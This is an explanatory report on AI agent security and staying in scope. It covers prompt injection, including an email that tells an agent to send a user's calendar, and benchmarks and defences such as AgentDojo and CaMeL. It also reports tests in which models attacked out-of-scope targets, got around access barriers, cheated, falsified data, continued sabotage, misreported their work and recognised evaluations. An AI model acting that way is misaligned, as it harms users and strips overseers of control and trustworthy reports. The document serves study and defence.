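### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker can also redirect an agent. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell instructions from information. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions it should not. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the user supplies the text, from indirect injection, in which the text arrives in outside material such as a web page. It cites earlier work that found prompt injections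 on public websites.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her unread emails, and in one of them a stranger tells the agent to send him her calendar. If the agent obeys, that doesn't mean it lacks skill. The stranger needed only her email address, not access to the agent or her account.

This is evasion, in the first section's terms, because the attacker alters an input, not the model. But the attack can let the attacker use all of the agent's abilities, whereas an attack on an image classifier produces only a wrong answer.

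### AgentDojo's three measures

Testing whether an agent keeps to its user's objective under such attacks requires defining success for both the user and the attacker. *AgentDojo* (2024) does this in a simulated environment with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which reports over 900 such pairs, the tasks involve office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. The hostile text appears where outsiders' text naturally would, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary program code then checks the result, such as whether money has moved, so the evaluation doesn't depend on another language model's judgment.

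AgentDojo reports three measures:

- task success without attack, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes
- task success under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task and does nothing harmful besides
- attacker success, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets what he wants

Three invented agents show why a buyer needs them all.

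| Agent | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attacker success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 72% | 3% |
| C | 30% | 28% | 0% |

Agent C has the best security score because it gives up whenever a task looks unusual, which makes it nearly useless. Agent A performs best when nobody attacks. In 25% of attacked cases, agent B neither finishes its task nor follows the attacker's instructions, so an attacker who only wants to cause disruption would succeed more often than the last column suggests. A contract could set a minimum for each kind of task success and a maximum for attacker success.

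Even if the attacker failed in all 629 cases, the true success rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. *AgentDojo* also describes the attacks and defences in its original tests as "relatively simple".

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in settings such as shopping and software development. Some of the outside text in AgentDyn contains helpful instructions, so an agent cannot do well by ignoring every outside instruction. Such an agent would look very safe in a test where all outside instructions were hostile, but in real use it could not follow the installation guide for a program it was supposed to install.

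### Results from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's safety tests of the model it released in September. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. In its current automated test of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same programme as the test, so part of the gain may come from Astra having adapted to that attacker's style.

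Gray Swan, an outside security company, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra with its safeguards switched on. The attacks were meant to make Astra take harmful actions, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The number of attempts is an essential part of that result. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and a 63% chance within 100. An attacker who emails strangers can make a hundred attempts, so a contract that limits attacker success should specify how many attempts it allows.

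Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release. They test how well the model withstands attacks that people had already found, some designed to beat other models, rather than adaptive attacks on Astra.

### When the attacker moves second

An attacker can study a published defence and adapt attacks to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences this way. Some were designed to protect language models against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were close to zero for most of the defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

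Adaptive attacks had also broken many image-classifier defences years earlier. A defence that an adaptive attack can break can still be worth having, because it stops lazy attackers and makes determined ones work harder. Not every attacker has a research team's skill and computing power.

### CaMeL and defences by design

Some engineers accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit what a fooled model can do. CaMeL, which wraps a language model in a stricter program, is the best-known example. It divides the work in three:

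1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan for the whole task, in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the outside text and extracts the pieces of information that the plan calls for.
3. An interpreter carries out the plan. It labels each piece of information with its origin, and before every use of a tool it checks whether the rules allow that tool to receive information from that source.

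Suppose the user asks an agent to find a client's address in an email and send her a report. Hostile text in the email cannot make the agent transfer money, because the plan contains no payment and the model that reads the email cannot add one. The text could still trick that model into extracting the attacker's address instead of the client's. The agent would then send the report to the attacker, unless the interpreter enforces a rule that reports may go only to addresses in the user's contact list.

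Like a certificate, the guarantee holds whatever words an attacker chooses. The attacker cannot add a step to the plan or override a rule, so adaptive rewording helps much less than it does against a filter. But the guarantee covers only what the rules cover, and somebody has to write the rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also finds that the restricted Python keeps features that make plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and it recommends a purpose-built language instead.

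This protection prevents the agent from completing some tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to do everything on a to-do list in a shared document. CaMeL cannot plan that work without reading the document, but basing the plan on the document would let untrusted text direct the agent, which CaMeL is meant to prevent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL is far more secure than three simpler defences and has a comparatively modest effect on usefulness. Those defences restrict the agent to the tools its task needs, mark outside text as untrusted, or repeat the user's request after the outside text.

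Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose a defence leaves 7 more tasks in every 100 unfinished but prevents 20 hijackings per 100 attacked tasks. If one hijacking does as much harm as 100 unfinished tasks, the defence prevents more harm than it causes once attackers target more than about one task in 290.

### Authorised scope as an objective

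Agents can also overstep their limits when there is no attacker. An agent that cannot open a file may look for somebody else's password, because that would get the job done. The objective then has two parts, and an agent that finishes its task can still fail. If $S$ is the set of actions the user has authorised, and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the actions the agent takes, then

$$\text{objective met} \iff \text{task completed, and } a_i \in S \text{ for every } i$$

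Nobody writes out $S$ in full. For example, a user who asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon doesn't also tell the agent not to cancel her hotel. OpenAI accepts in Astra's system card that a well-aligned model should recognise some actions as inappropriate even if nothing forbids or blocks them.

OpenAI measured this with office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, though each had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions on when the agent must stop and ask. Users get the policy by default. The table shows how often things went wrong.

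| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful or unauthorised outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The written policy more than halved the overall rate for Sol but made little difference to Astra, whose rate was already much lower. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. A bank would still want to know the rate in ordinary use before letting an agent make payments.

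In another test, the agents worked without the safeguards present in normal use and ran into barriers, such as a message denying access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied a related problem it calls cheating, in which a model uses unintended or unauthorised means to complete a test. Every model it checked tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and attributes much of the difference to how developers train their models. If that is right, developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as models become more able, but they may be able to reduce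 it by changing how they train them.

### AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI reported on 28 September 2026, according to its list of publications, that Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people build into their own systems. AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. It tested the model before public release and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach any real network or harm anyone.

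Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack on targets outside its scope:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

Astra's system card, published on 3 September, gives different figures from AISI's testing. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). It is unclear why 12% is so far below 29.2%, so only figures from the same report can safely be compared. The system card's two figures suggest that clearer instructions prevented most of the violations. But with only two failures, the true rate under the clearer instructions could be as high as about 1.4%.

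Help Net Security reports that Astra asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, while the two older models never did. But in 27% of cases Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that they were automated. A rule that an agent must ask for permission protects people only if the agent must also wait for a person to answer.

OpenAI had run a test with a similar purpose and got the opposite ranking. It gave models extremely hard security problems and planted a tempting shortcut in a part of the test system they had no permission to attack. Without the normal safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden part in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked forbidden targets more than four times as often as Sol. Both tests measure whether an agent stays within its scope, but a buyer who had seen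 only one would have wrongly predicted the result of the other. A contract about scope therefore has to list the kinds of situation it covers, just as a contract about images has to list conditions such as fog and snow.

AISI also has unplanned results from the real internet. In the summer of 2026, it discovered that agents in one of its routine tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI describes the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers for OpenAI's model and given the agents live internet access to download tools, but had not told them what else they could use it for. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

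That omission explains some of the behaviour but doesn't excuse it. A human security tester given the same instructions would have understood that strangers' computers were off limits. Still, the drop from 12% to 0.4% in the simulations suggests that stating even obvious limits in the instructions is well worthwhile.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On the same day AISI published its results, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according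 to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", in which an agent stops before it has finished. Jain said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This resembles the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers. An agent that stops at every obstacle will never overstep, but it will finish fewer tasks than one that works around every obstacle by means its user would have refused.

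The decision is a rare public example of a developer holding back a finished model because it failed on scope. It also shows how much of such a contract can remain private, since Jain mentioned a bar but the reports of the decision don't quantify it, list the tests or give the margin by which the model missed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents it as a model for complex professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. According to the system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on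 its work.

Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved version 6.1. Version 6.2's reporting may be much better than 6.1's but still worse than version 6's, or OpenAI may have decided that the remaining problem was acceptable. Outsiders cannot tell which without a published minimum standard.

### When a model may recognise a test

A road-sign classifier cannot behave well only during its examination. A language model might, because it can work out from the details of a task that it is probably in a test. Let $r$ be the share of test runs in which it does so, $f_{\text{rec}}$ its failure rate in those runs, and $f_{\text{un}}$ its failure rate in the others. The tester observes the average:

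$$f_{\text{test}} = r\, f_{\text{rec}} + (1-r)\, f_{\text{un}}$$

Suppose a model recognises half of its tests, never fails in those, and fails in 4% of the others. The tester measures a 2% failure rate, but in real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate is close to 4%. Tests can also overstate the failure rate. If the model is careless in the tests it recognises because nothing there is real, and fails in 10% of them but only 1% of the others, the tester measures 5.5%, while the rate in real use is close to 1%.

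In AISI's tests, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. However, AISI points out that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated and then went beyond their scope. If Astra made the same mistake, it would lose whatever restraint it shows when it believes its targets are real.

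The more favourable results could err in the opposite direction. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave Astra a task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. AISI gives a similar warning about its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. In those tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt that was already under way 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

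Testers can directly measure how well models recognise tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined both how four models behave and how readily they distinguish tests from deployment. Testers can also make the tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agents, had Astra and Sol each redo the last step, and simulated the results of their actions. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

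At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, so a company with many users can still see a rare failure regularly. The comparison used real tasks, which makes it more convincing than one based on invented scenarios. However, Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work.

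OpenAI then excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This check is sensible if models write down their suspicions, but they may not. When OpenAI asked models to control the form or content of their written reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. Astra also tends to write shorter reasoning that reveals less. The system card for version 6.2 reports even more signs of evaluation awareness, according to thezvi.

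If tests before release are hard to interpret, operators have to rely more on monitoring the agent in use. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever customers use it with tools. To test such monitoring, the company told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it. A strict monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions missed almost nothing. The system OpenAI uses in practice, which also has to sort alarms by urgency, sometimes failed to alert the security team.

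When a monitoring system raises an alarm, somebody also has to respond in time. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was meant to work offline contacted a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.
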